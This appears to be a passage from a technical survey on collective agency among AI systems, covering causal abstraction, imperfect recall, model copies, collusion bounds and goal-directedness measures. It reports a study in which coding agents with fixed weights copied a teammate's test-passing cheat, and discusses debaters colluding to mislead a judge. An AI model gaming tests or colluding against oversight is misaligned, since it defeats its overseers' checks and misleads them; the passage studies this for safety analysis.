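Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents by experiment gives a different answer for members with a shared goal. They apply it to an assistance game, in which a human and a robot have the same utility but only the human knows the human's preferences. The human makes two decisions, the robot makes two after watching the human, and all four affect that utility. The procedure assigns all four decisions to one agent because it groups decisions that respond to the same utility for its own sake.

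Kenton and colleagues consider this result a mistake and attribute it to their assumption that each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate cluster, which fails here. For the same reason, the procedure would find one agent in the game with payoffs 1 and 2, where the abstraction test rejects the one-agent model if the members play best responses. For the actor and critic, the procedure finds two agents while the abstraction test accepts a one-agent model, so neither method is always stricter than the other.

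The two tests give different results because they measure different things. The discovery procedure holds every decision rule but one fixed and records what the remaining rule responds to. It therefore identifies the purpose of each decision, but can't detect whether the members' choices fit together. The abstraction test lets all the members respond at once and compares the result with what a single decision-maker would do. It measures coordination, which doesn't require the members to have the same goals.

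A simple assistance game shows how a group with a shared goal can differ from a single agent. A person wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee otherwise, and can press one of two buttons. A robot sees which button the person pressed and brings a drink. Both get 1 if it is the right drink and 0 if it isn't. If they settle on a code, such as left for tea and right for coffee, they always get 1. But in another equilibrium, the person always presses the left button and the robot always brings tea, so they get 0.6 on average. The person has no reason to press the other button, since tea would come anyway, and the robot has no reason to respond to the button, since the person presses the same one whichever drink they want. A single agent that knew the preference and fetched the drink would bring the right one every time and get 1.

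Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might help to separate agents with the same utility. An agent has sufficient recall if its decision rules don't form a loop in the mechanised graph. In the tea example, the best way for the person to press the buttons depends on how the robot reads them, and vice versa. This is a loop, so the person and the robot would count as two agents under this condition. But a single agent with a poor memory can have the same kind of loop, and would also count as two.

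### A team as one forgetful agent

One can also accept the procedure's result and treat a team as a single agent that makes many decisions and doesn't remember everything. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) provides the theory for this. An agent has perfect recall if, at every decision, it knows everything it observed and did at earlier ones. A team lacks perfect recall unless its members pass on everything they observe and do.

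*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) distinguishes between forgetting something and never having observed what another player did. For a team, which of these applies depends on whether one treats the members as separate agents or as a single agent. A testing program that never learned what the coding program changed hasn't forgotten anything, but the two programs, treated as one agent, have forgotten the change.

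Sufficient recall is easier to achieve than perfect recall because a member can lack information that doesn't affect its best rule. For example, the testing program doesn't need a record of the order in which the coding program edited the files if only the finished code affects the result.

Fox and colleagues distinguish two kinds of imperfect recall: a forgetful agent no longer knows what it saw or chose at an earlier decision, while an absent-minded agent doesn't know whether it has already made the decision it faces. In the mechanised graph, a forgetful agent has a separate rule for each decision, and an absent-minded agent has one rule with arrows to several decisions. If that rule is random, each arrow stands for an independent draw from it.

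If agents randomise separately at each decision, a game without sufficient recall may have no equilibrium. Fox and colleagues' examples include a version of matching pennies, which can also be read as a game between Alice and a team of two. Alice shows heads or tails. One team member submits a move in advance and the other confirms it on the day, but they can't communicate. If the team's two moves disagree, the team loses 1. If they agree, the team loses 1 to Alice when they match her coin and wins 1 from her otherwise.

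The game has no equilibrium, because someone always has a reason to change strategy. If Alice shows heads more than half the time, the team does best by playing tails both times, but then Alice should switch to tails. The same argument applies if she favours tails. If she shows each side half the time, the team does best when its two moves agree. Without communication, its members can ensure this only by always playing the same fixed side, and then Alice should always match it.

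### What shared randomness adds

The team can solve this problem with a single coin toss before the game. If both members play the side the coin lands on, their moves always agree and Alice can't predict them. The team's expected payoff is 0, and neither Alice nor the team can do better by changing rules. With two separate coins, the members would disagree half the time, and the team would lose 0.5 on average.

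Such a random choice among complete plans is called a mixed policy, and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium only if mixed policies are allowed. In the graph, the shared coin is an extra variable with arrows to all of the team's decisions. For a group of AI systems, the coin might be a random seed that every member can read. A model of the group should include this seed, because removing it can change what the group can do.

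A team gains less from randomising when it has no opponent to outguess. Fox and colleagues prove that if the other agents' behaviour is fixed, an agent that is not absent-minded has a deterministic decision rule that does at least as well as any random one. A shared coin flip can still help the members choose between equally good plans.

Members with different goals can benefit as well. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator randomly draws a plan for everyone and tells each agent its own part, and no agent gains by deviating. Fox and colleagues study a hiring game in which half of the workers are hard-working, half are lazy, and each can send one of two free signals. The firm gets 10 from hiring a hard worker, 0 from hiring a lazy one and 6 from hiring nobody. A job is worth 4 to a hard worker and 6 to a lazy one. Hiring everyone would give the firm 5 on average, so it hires nobody. A mediator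 who hands out complete plans at the start can't change this.

A mediator that gives each recommendation only when the decision comes up can do better. It picks one of the signals at random and reveals it only to hard workers, so lazy workers must guess. The firm hires anyone who sends the right signal. Two-thirds of those workers are hard-working, so hiring them gives the firm an expected payoff of 6⅔, which is more than 6. The worker's overall expected payoff is now 3.5 and the firm's is 6.5.

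Their total of 10 is the most that any rules could give them, so the pair does as well as a single agent maximising the total. The pair still isn't a collective agent by the abstraction test, because ignoring the mediator and hiring nobody remains a solution. But the example suggests that a program that gives instructions step by step, as many AI orchestration programs do, can produce coordination that a briefing at the start can't.

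### Copies of one model

Copies of one model that receive the same input and can't tell themselves apart are in the position of an absent-minded agent. Fox and colleagues illustrate absent-mindedness with a driver who passes two exits and can't tell which one is coming up. Taking the first exit pays 0, taking the second pays 4, and taking neither pays 1. The driver gets 0 by always exiting and 1 by never exiting. Exiting with probability *p* at each junction gives

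4*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²,

which is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing one coin before the trip doesn't help, because the driver would then do the same thing at both exits and get at most 1. A driver who could tell the exits apart would get 4.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that an agent acting alone may need to randomise if it has imperfect recall, but never if it has perfect recall. It adds that imperfect recall is easier to model in AI agents than in people, because it is clear what an AI agent will remember.

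In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study teams whose members share a payoff and follow the same rule. In one example, two identical self-driving taxis can each serve people going home or people going to work. The payoff is 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group.

| How the taxis choose | Expected payoff |
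|---|---|
| Both follow the same fixed rule | 1 |
| Both follow the same rule, which is to toss a coin | 1.5 |
| One goes home and the other to work | 2 |

The coin toss is the best the taxis can do with a common rule. It is also a Nash equilibrium, because when one taxi tosses a coin, nothing the other does changes the expected payoff. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that in a team with a common payoff, if no small change to the shared rule helps, no member can gain by changing its own rule alone. Training a single set of weights for both taxis could therefore stop at the coin toss, although the taxis could do better by following different rules.

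Sharing a rule can lower the payoff in larger groups too. In another of their examples, ten robots get 1 if they all choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*. If each robot chose *b* with probability 0.1 and *c* otherwise, exactly one would choose *b* only 39% of the time. Robots with a common rule therefore do better if they all choose *a*. A single agent controlling all ten would assign *b* to one robot and *c* to the rest.

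Running the same model helps with some ties and hurts with others. Copies that follow the same fixed rule always coordinate when (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally good, but always fail when (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally good, because they choose the same action. Language models that aren't exact copies show a similar pattern. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that language models coordinate extremely well on similar actions, but are worse than people at continuing to act differently when that is rewarded.

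Copies also raise a problem for the formalism. Jørgensen and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues, give each object variable its own mechanism variable. Two copies that share a rule have two actions but only one mechanism variable. If changing the weights changes both copies' rules, an experimenter can't change one while holding the other fixed. Fox and colleagues' graphs allow one rule to govern several decisions, but the definition of a mechanised abstraction doesn't cover such graphs.

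Giving each copy its own mechanism variable and requiring the two to be equal would mean that the variables were no longer logically independent. Merging the copies' actions into a single variable would restore the one-to-one pairing, but it would put one decision node in the detailed model before anyone had tested whether the copies act as one agent.

If the weights are frozen, a better solution is to count each copy's prompt as part of its mechanism. A copy's decision rule is then the model's behavior under that prompt, and an experimenter can change one copy's prompt without changing the others. This suits a software team in which one model plays three roles under three prompts. It doesn't help when the experiment involves retraining, since new weights would change all three rules at once.

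### How copies reason about each other

Copies with different goals may still cooperate because they are copies. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does. But a player facing an exact copy might reason that the copy will make the same choice, so cooperating will yield 3 and defecting will yield 1. Under evidential decision theory, the player should cooperate because its own choice is evidence about the copy's, but under causal decision theory it should defect because neither choice causes the other.

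Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, avoid this dispute by asking which policies two people would choose for their AI agents. Each agent sees a single number, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are, and cooperates if it is at or below a threshold set by the agent's policy. In the example, this number is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1.

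If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and each person gets 3. If one person lowers their threshold to 0.9, their agent defects 20% of the time, which raises that person's payoff by 0.2. But the other agent then sees a larger difference and defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first person's payoff by 0.3, so they end up with 2.9 instead of 3.

Agents can learn to cooperate in this way, but they need some pretraining. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation gives −1 and full defection gives −5. Networks that started from random weights generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.8. Mutual defection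 remains an equilibrium in the threshold game, so similarity makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) represent similarity as a number *b*, the probability that if one player changed its rule, the other would make the same change. When *b* = 0, their solutions are ordinary Nash equilibria in which everyone uses the same rule. When *b* = 1, the players reason as exact copies.

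Under this definition, when both members are choosing 0 in Jørgensen and colleagues' game with payoffs 1 and 2, a member expects a payoff of 2*b* from switching to 1, compared with 1 from staying. If *b* is above 1/2, (0, 0) is no longer a solution and only (1, 1) is left, as under first-mover rationality. If the payoffs were 1.9 and 2, *b* would have to be above 0.95 to rule out (0, 0).

Even exact copies don't always act as a single agent would. Kundu and colleagues prove that exact copies adopt the best plan in which every copy uses the same rule. In the taxi example, that plan is the coin toss, which is worth 1.5, while a single agent would get 2. Exact copies are also rare in practice, because they need the same base model at the same numerical precision, the same software around it and the same prompt.

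Kundu and colleagues also told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and seldom mentioned the combined payoff, so a pair can cooperate without either member adopting a goal for the pair.

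Some models cooperated even when the similarity score was meaningless or unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that supposedly came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable. An experimenter who mentions in a prompt that all members run the same model may therefore create the coordination that the test was supposed to find.

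## Ruling out a collective agent

Showing that one simpler model fails to match a group doesn't prove that the group isn't a collective agent. Another modeller could align the variables or translate interventions differently, or choose another utility function. Ruling out collective agency requires an argument that covers all these choices at once. Jørgensen and colleagues give a first argument of this kind in their Proposition 16.

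It applies to members with an *independent mechanism*, meaning that they use the same decision rule whatever the settings of the other mechanism variables. Such a member can still react to what it observes. For example, a script that releases software when the tests pass and holds it back when they fail has an independent mechanism, as long as it keeps doing this when failed releases become more expensive.

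In a slightly corrected form, the proposition is that a group's node can't be a non-trivial agent in a simpler model if:

1. the simpler model is a strong abstraction, so that some intervention on the real system corresponds to each setting of its mechanisms
2. every member that the node stands for has an independent mechanism
3. the node's inputs include everything that these members observe, and keep different observations distinct.

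### Why the result holds

A team of three scripts can't be a non-trivial agent in a simpler model that meets these conditions. If it were, there would be two contexts in which it behaved differently after observing the same things, such as one where failed releases do little harm and one where they do a lot. The proof shows that no such pair of contexts exists.

1. Because the abstraction is strong, one intervention on the real system produces the cheap context and another produces the expensive one. Neither changes the scripts' rules directly.
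2. The scripts don't respond to either intervention, so their rules stay the same. Given the same observations, every combination of their actions has the same probability in both cases.
3. The node's inputs preserve those observations. Given the same inputs, the team's translated action therefore also has the same probabilities in both cases.
4. The simpler model must agree with the translated results of the detailed one, so its node behaves in the same way in both contexts.

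The same steps work for any two contexts. They don't use a utility function or a rationality relation, so the claim fails whichever goal we choose for the team.

Without the first condition, the simpler model could include contexts that no translated intervention produces, as with the clockwork mouse. Without the second, a single adaptive member, such as a router, could change the whole group's behaviour.

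The third condition prevents a change in the observations from looking like a change in the rule. Suppose a script releases software after a mild bug report and holds it back after a severe one, but the simpler model records only that there was a report. If the code gets worse and the share of mild reports falls from 80% to 20%, the share of reports followed by a release also falls from 80% to 20%. In the simpler model, the team seems to have become more cautious after the same observation, although the script hasn't changed.

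Merging observations is harmless if the members respond the same way to each of them. Merging actions is always harmless here, because if every combination of actions has the same probability in two contexts, any summary of those actions also has the same probability in both.

### A fixed rule that looks like an agent

The published condition on observations is too weak. It only requires the map for the node's inputs to keep different values distinct, which is trivially true if the node has no inputs. The following example, which isn't in the paper, shows that the result can fail in that case.

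A member sees a signal and copies it. Someone sets the signal to be always 0 or always 1. The member gets a reward of 1 if its action matches the signal and 0 if not. Its decision rule is "copy the signal" in both cases, so it has an independent mechanism.

The simpler model contains only the action and the reward. It leaves out the signal, but the mechanism that sets the signal becomes part of how the reward is determined. In this model, action 1 brings the reward if the signal is always 1, and action 0 does if the signal is always 0.

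| Signal | Member's action | Rule in the detailed model | Rule in the simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | Copy the signal | Choose 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | Copy the signal | Choose 1 |

The two models make the same predictions about interventions. Changing the signal from 1 to 0 leads to action 0 and a reward, and forcing the member to choose 0 while the signal is 1 leads to no reward. These interventions reach every setting of the simpler model, so the abstraction is strong. The decision-maker in that model always chooses the action that brings the reward, and it changes its action without observing anything. It is therefore a non-trivial agent, even though the real member never changes its rule.

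An experimenter could expose the copier by rewarding mismatches, since the copier would keep copying and get nothing, whereas an agent that wanted the reward would switch. But the modeller may leave this intervention out of the mapping to the simpler model. Even a strong abstraction allows this, because other interventions already cover every setting of that model.

The example works only because the signal stays constant. If the signal varied at random from round to round, the member would match it every time, while a decision-maker that couldn't see it would match it half the time, so the two models would make different predictions.

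If the simpler model includes the signal as an input to the decision, the rule is "copy the signal" in both contexts, and there no longer appears to be an agent. The copier still counts as an agent in the trivial sense, since copying is always a best response.

A model can sometimes omit an observation and still be valid. In a variant of the actor-critic system, the actor could read the critic's predictions before acting and follow the fixed rule "take the action with the higher prediction". The one-agent model, which omits the predictions, would still be valid, and the adaptation would come from the critic. A group of frozen language models that reads a shared memory could work the same way, with the memory in the critic's role.

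### Language models with frozen weights

If a language model's decision rule is the function from everything it reads to its probabilities over outputs, then freezing its weights and settings gives the model an independent mechanism. But a frozen model can still adapt a great deal through what it reads. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model on 109 tasks in four environments, such as a code repository and a database. The model's average success rate was 28.8% when it started each task afresh and 49.4% when it could read its earlier attempts and their results. Training the weights as well raised the rate only to 51.6%.

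Whether Proposition 16 applies to such a model depends on how one represents this text in the graph. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that changes as the context grows, although the weights stay the same. *MemCo* (2026), which pools the experience of several agents, instead treats the retrieved memory as an input to the policy, alongside the goal and the current state. Both descriptions are accurate, but they have different consequences for a group.

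| Where the messages and memory appear | Are the members' rules fixed? | Does the result apply? |
|---|---|---|
| As observations in both models | Yes | Yes, if the simpler model is a strong abstraction and keeps different texts distinct |
| As observations in the detailed model only | Yes | No, because the group may look like an agent, as the copier does |
| As part of the members' decision rules | No | No |

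When a group's members are copies of one model, it helps to count each copy's prompt as part of its mechanism. This puts the group in the last row.

Even the first row is demanding, because small differences in a text can matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents with fixed weights a shared record of their teammates' work. Their tasks included a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, adding one line to the record about an audit that had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In a simpler model that included the teammates' code but not this line, the same group would seem to respond differently to the same observation.

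A causal graph can also omit the text that most affects what agents do. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents continuing the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32% if their first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had not. A graph that included the notes but not the conversation would therefore miss most of the effect of seeing the cheat.

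To be safe, the simpler model would have to keep nearly everything the members read, so its inputs would have as many possible values as there are possible transcripts. Such a model would still be useful for a proof, but it would not simplify much.

If the result doesn't apply, that isn't evidence that the group *is* an agent. Models may change their behaviour after reading something without responding to the consequences of their actions. Kwon and colleagues showed six small and mid-range models earlier attempts at programming problems, with true, random or reversed scores. Examples with true scores led to better results than no examples, random scores and reversed scores in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In another 133, the examples helped, but true scores did no better than at least one of the random and reversed versions. Imitation explains this pattern better than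 the pursuit of high scores does.

### How much assurance it gives

Where the result's conditions hold, any change in how the group responds to its situation must come through something its members read, so an overseer who logs every input has a record of everything that could have caused the change.

Many deployed systems don't meet the conditions for long. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company retrains its coding agent on real users' interactions and releases a new version every five hours. The result could apply between two versions, but over a week the agent's rule may change in response to how users react. If a member's prompt is rewritten, the result applies only if both models include the prompt among the observations.

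Shared memory can change even when nobody retrains or re-prompts the members. *EpiCon* (2026) lets groups of agents add lessons to a common memory bank and reuse them without changing any weights. To rely on Proposition 16, an operator would have to treat the bank as an observation or freeze it too. Freezing it doesn't necessarily remove its benefits, since *EpiCon* reports that a frozen bank also improves performance.

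Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like this to check safety methods that depend on AI systems *not* cooperating. In debate, for example, two systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth, and the method could fail if they colluded. Proposition 16 seems to give limited protection against such collusion. Two frozen debaters might have learned during training to steer the judge towards the same false answer, and they could keep doing so by following fixed rules even though the proposition rules out a non-trivial collective agent.

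The same is true of groups that pursue a goal flexibly. Suppose frozen AI models read in their prompts that failed releases have become expensive, and together they choose the best new plan. If both causal models of the group treat the prompts as observations, the group's rule hasn't changed, so the group isn't a non-trivial agent. It may still be as effective and as dangerous as a group that is. A company therefore can't use the result to justify skipping tests of what its agents do together.

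### What no theorem covers yet

Jørgensen and colleagues call for a fuller theory of when collective agency emerges and when it doesn't. Nobody has yet proved a general theorem for when it *must* emerge. Such a theorem would need conditions on how the members coordinate, because a shared goal isn't enough.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) represents each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and uses rules for pooling opinions to combine several agents into a higher-level one. Because it starts from these distributions instead of interventions in a causal model, it doesn't directly show whether the combined agent would meet the causal definition.

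There is also no theorem that limits collective agency when members adapt only slightly. Proposition 16 no longer applies if even one member's rule shifts by a tenth of a percentage point. A useful limit would require a measure of how much each member adapts. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, suggests measuring how quickly a system adapts to an intervention and how well it performs afterwards, but doesn't extend these measures to groups.

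If members act independently given what they observe, a crude limit on how much the probability of any joint outcome can change, given the same observations, is the sum of the changes in the members' rules. For example, if each of three members changes its probabilities by at most one percentage point, the group's probabilities can change by at most three percentage points.

This limit is useless for large groups. Suppose 101 members vote independently, and a change in the world raises each member's probability of voting yes from 45% to 55%. The probability of a yes majority then rises from about 16% to about 84%. With 1,001 members, it rises from below 0.1% to above 99.9%. A group can therefore reverse its decision almost completely even if each member adapts only a little.

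## Measuring how nearly a group acts as one agent

A mechanised abstraction requires the one-agent model and the detailed model to agree exactly under every translated intervention. Few real groups will meet that standard. Staff sometimes misread a memo, and language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that treats a group of either as one agent will sometimes be slightly wrong. A one-agent model could still be useful if we knew how far off it was, just as engineers use the ideal gas law although no real gas obeys it exactly.

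### Worst case or average

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) compare the same two routes as in exact abstraction, one through each model, but allow the results to differ. The simple model's error is the largest distance between the two results under any permitted intervention, and the abstraction is exact if this error is zero. They let the user choose how to measure distance, because people care about different mistakes. A safety regulator might count only wrong predictions about faulty releases, while the software company's managers might also count wrong predictions about delays.

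*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) uses the average error instead, weighting each intervention by how much the user cares about it. The paper warns that a low average can hide a large error. Suppose a one-agent model of the software team is right about 99 changes and completely wrong about the hundredth, in which the human reviewer goes on leave. Its average error is 1% and its worst error is 100%. The average may be good enough for a manager planning next month's work, but probably not for someone checking the team for safety.

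Judging a model by its worst case can also be too strict when that case is unlikely. A thermostat set to 70°F could in principle reach that average by superheating one corner of the room and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the modeller assign a probability to each detailed way of carrying out an intervention and average the model's error over them. For an AI group, "make failed releases more expensive" could mean telling every member or telling only one, and a one-agent model might be accurate only if every member is told.

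A low error isn't very useful if the simple model carries little information. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives the extreme case of a model with a single possible state, which has no error and carries no information. An example is a model of the software team that predicts only "the team will do something".

Jørgensen and colleagues think the right measure of approximate abstraction depends on the application. In a trial on simulated countries, they use the average squared error over a fixed distribution of interventions.

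### The pollution game

In their simulation, the citizens of each country vote on how much the country will pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the total for all countries. The number *a* measures what the citizen gains from polluting activity, *b* how quickly the gains run out, and *d* the harm from global pollution. An intervention lowers *a* for some or all citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

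The simpler model has one decision-maker per country, with a utility function of the same form:

*Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*²

So the simulation tests, for each country, whether one decision-maker can stand in for the citizens, not whether the world is one agent.

To find the equilibrium between countries, suppose that a country takes the others' pollution as given. If it pollutes slightly more, its utility changes at the rate *A* − 2*Bq* − 2*DQ*. At the best choice this rate is zero, which gives

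*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

Adding up this equation over all countries and solving for the total gives

*Q* = ½ Σ(*A*/*B*) / (1 + Σ(*D*/*B*)).

Take two countries with *A* = *B* = 1 and *D* = 0.1. The total is 1/1.2 = 0.833, and each country pollutes 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.833 = 0.417. Now lower *A* to 0.8 in the first country only. The total falls to 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. The first country pollutes 0.4 − 0.075 = 0.325, and the second pollutes 0.5 − 0.075 = 0.425. Nobody in the second country has changed their mind about anything, but it pollutes a little more because an extra unit does less harm when the total is lower. (Game theorists call this a potential game, which matters for whether the two countries together could count as an agent.)

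### Five countries and three voting rules

The simulation divides 1,000 citizens among five countries, with between 99 and 412 in each. Each citizen's *a* is a random number between 0.35 and 0.65, and *b* and *d* also vary from person to person. An intervention lowers each citizen's *a* by up to 0.1, and the average reduction differs from country to country. With every parameter in the middle of its range, total pollution before any intervention is about 8.3 units.

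Jørgensen and colleagues compare three ways for a country to turn its citizens' preferences into a level of pollution.

- In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their whole utility functions, and a system of payments makes honesty the best policy. The country then picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens.
- In median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens prefer.
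- With a random dictator, a lottery picks one citizen and the country follows that person's preferences.

The equilibrium formulas depend on *A*, *B* and *D* only through two ratios: *α* = *A*/*B*, which is roughly the country's taste for pollution, and *δ* = *D*/*B*, which measures how much the country cuts back when total pollution rises. To estimate *δ* for a country, the researchers did not intervene on that country's citizens. They changed preferences in the other countries ten times and fitted a line to the country's pollution plotted against the total. They assumed that interventions change *α* but never *δ*.

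They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions. Its input is the changes to all 1,000 citizens' preferences, and its output is one *α* for each country, which the equilibrium formulas convert into predicted pollution. The researchers tested the network on 500 other interventions and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the equilibrium without any intervention. The errors below are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

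| | VCG | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error of the one-agent-per-country model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Improvement over the baseline | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that for VCG and median voting, "the collective agency framework effectively captures how interventions affect outcomes". They present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism.

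### How much of the fit comes from agency

The one-agent model is exact under VCG, as the researchers point out, and they include the rule as a case with a known answer. A country using VCG maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. Each utility has the form *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², and so does their sum, with the country's *A*, *B* and *D* equal to the sums of its citizens' *a*s, *b*s and *d*s. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from imperfect training of the network, which probably also causes some of the 0.142 error in the median result.

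Under median voting, a one-agent model is not guaranteed to fit, but there is a simple reason to expect that it will fit well. Each citizen's preferred level follows the same formula as a country's, with *a*, *b* and *d* in place of *A*, *B* and *D*. As long as the same person is the median voter, the country behaves exactly like an agent with that person's utility function. The model is inaccurate only when an intervention changes who the median voter is, and in a country with hundreds of citizens the new median voter will usually prefer nearly the same level as the old one. The improvement over the baseline ranged from 78% in a country of 107 citizens to 93% in the largest country.

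It's less clear that the low error is evidence of agency, because the model can fit almost anything. If we rearrange the equilibrium formula, we get

*α* = 2(*q* + *δQ*).

So whatever the countries do, some set of *α*s explains it perfectly. Suppose the two countries in the earlier example polluted 0.9 and 0.1 for no reason. The total is 1, so *α* = 2 for the first country and 0.4 for the second, and with these values both appear to be playing best responses. A network that could predict pollution directly could therefore do just as well by predicting *α*. The network has about 260,000 adjustable weights, so it can learn many relationships that have nothing to do with agency.

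The error also doesn't depend on whether a country responds to anything. If a treaty fixed a country's pollution at 2 units, the fitted line would be flat, *δ* would be 0, and a constant *α* of 4 would predict the country's behaviour perfectly.

The baseline doesn't help test for agency, because it predicts no change and any method that learns roughly how interventions affect pollution will beat it. A fairer comparison would be a network of the same size that predicts pollution directly from citizens' preferences, without modelling countries as utility maximisers. If it did equally well, the assumption of agency would not have improved the predictions.

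Dyer and colleagues made a comparison like this for an epidemic. Their detailed model is a grid of people who catch a disease from their neighbours, recover, and later become susceptible again. They fitted three simpler models of the number of people in each condition: the standard equations for an epidemic, a neural network without those equations, and a hybrid of the two. When the training data included lockdowns, the pure network's squared error was only about 4% higher than the hybrid's. When the training data left lockdowns out but the tests included them, its error was 2.7 times the hybrid's. Knowing how epidemics work thus helped mainly with interventions that the models had never seen. (Even the hybrid could then go badly wrong. In one example it predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections.)

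The same is probably true of agency, and Jørgensen and colleagues mention a suitable use: asking how one country would react if another adopted some policy. In the two-country example, suppose an outside power holds the second country's pollution at 0.2. The one-agent model predicts that the first country will choose (1 − 0.04)/2.2 = 0.436. A network that has learned only how citizens' preferences affect pollution cannot predict this response. If the citizens' votes did produce 0.436, that would be much better evidence that the country acts as an agent than a low error on 500 more interventions of a familiar kind.

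One could also make the model less flexible by letting each country's *α* depend only on the preferences of its own citizens. Without this restriction, the network may use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to set each *α*, so one country's apparent tastes can change because of events in another. The restricted model would have to explain every reaction to foreign events through *δ* alone, and it might be unable to.

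### A lottery is hard to predict

Once the lottery has picked the dictators, the outcome is an equilibrium between them, so each country acts exactly like an agent with its dictator's utility function. The random dictator gets a poor result because the model has to predict a single number without information about which dictators were picked, so the result doesn't show that agency is missing.

A rough calculation from the simulation's parameter ranges, which isn't in the paper, suggests that, added up over the five countries, the outcome of one lottery differs from the average outcome by about 4.5 units. No single-number prediction can do much better than that, even if it captures the effect of the intervention perfectly. The baseline's error was 4.645, so no model could have improved on it by more than a few per cent. The network did worse than the baseline, probably because it had fitted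 some of the chance variation in its training data.

The researchers had already tried to make the model work better for this rule. When the lottery picks a dictator who likes polluting, the country's pollution and the total rise together, which would have distorted the estimate of *δ*. They used the average of the citizens' own values instead.

A country with a random dictator has no single utility function that explains its choices from one draw to the next. But other kinds of randomness can produce the same error. A country with one stable goal would score just as badly if its clumsy officials missed their target by equally large random amounts. Separating the two cases would mean comparing whole probability distributions, as the definition of a mechanised abstraction already requires. A model in which each country draws its utility function at random from those of its citizens would then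 fit the random dictator exactly, and it would describe the country as a different agent each time.

### Goal-directedness as a quantity

Prediction error measures how well a one-agent model fits, but not how much of the fit is due to a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for a single agent, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), that comes closer to measuring how much the goal contributes. MEG follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict what it will do.

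To calculate it for a given utility function, one proceeds as follows.

1. List every level of expected utility that some decision rule could achieve.
2. For each level, find the most random rule that achieves it. The result is a family of rules that runs from the best possible, through pure chance, to the worst possible.
3. Find the rule in this family that best predicts the system's actual behaviour.
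4. Subtract the score of a forecaster who considers every option equally likely.

Using the most random rule at each level means that the prediction assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how good it is at pursuing it. In symbols,

MEG = max over *p* of E[ Σ ( log *p*(*D* | observations) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *p* is a rule from the family, the sum runs over the system's decisions *D*, *n* is the number of options at each decision, and E is the average over what the system actually does. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

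For a single decision, each rule in the family gives every option a probability proportional to exp(*β* × the option's expected utility). If *β* is 0, all options are equally likely. If *β* is large and positive, the system nearly always picks the best option, and if *β* is negative, the system avoids its supposed goal.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction from the family is that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability this prediction gives to what happens is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72. For a forecaster who gives each side a probability of 0.5, it is −1. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.28 bits, or 0.19 with the natural logarithms the paper uses. A mouse that always went towards the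 cheese would score 1 bit, and one that moved at random would score 0.

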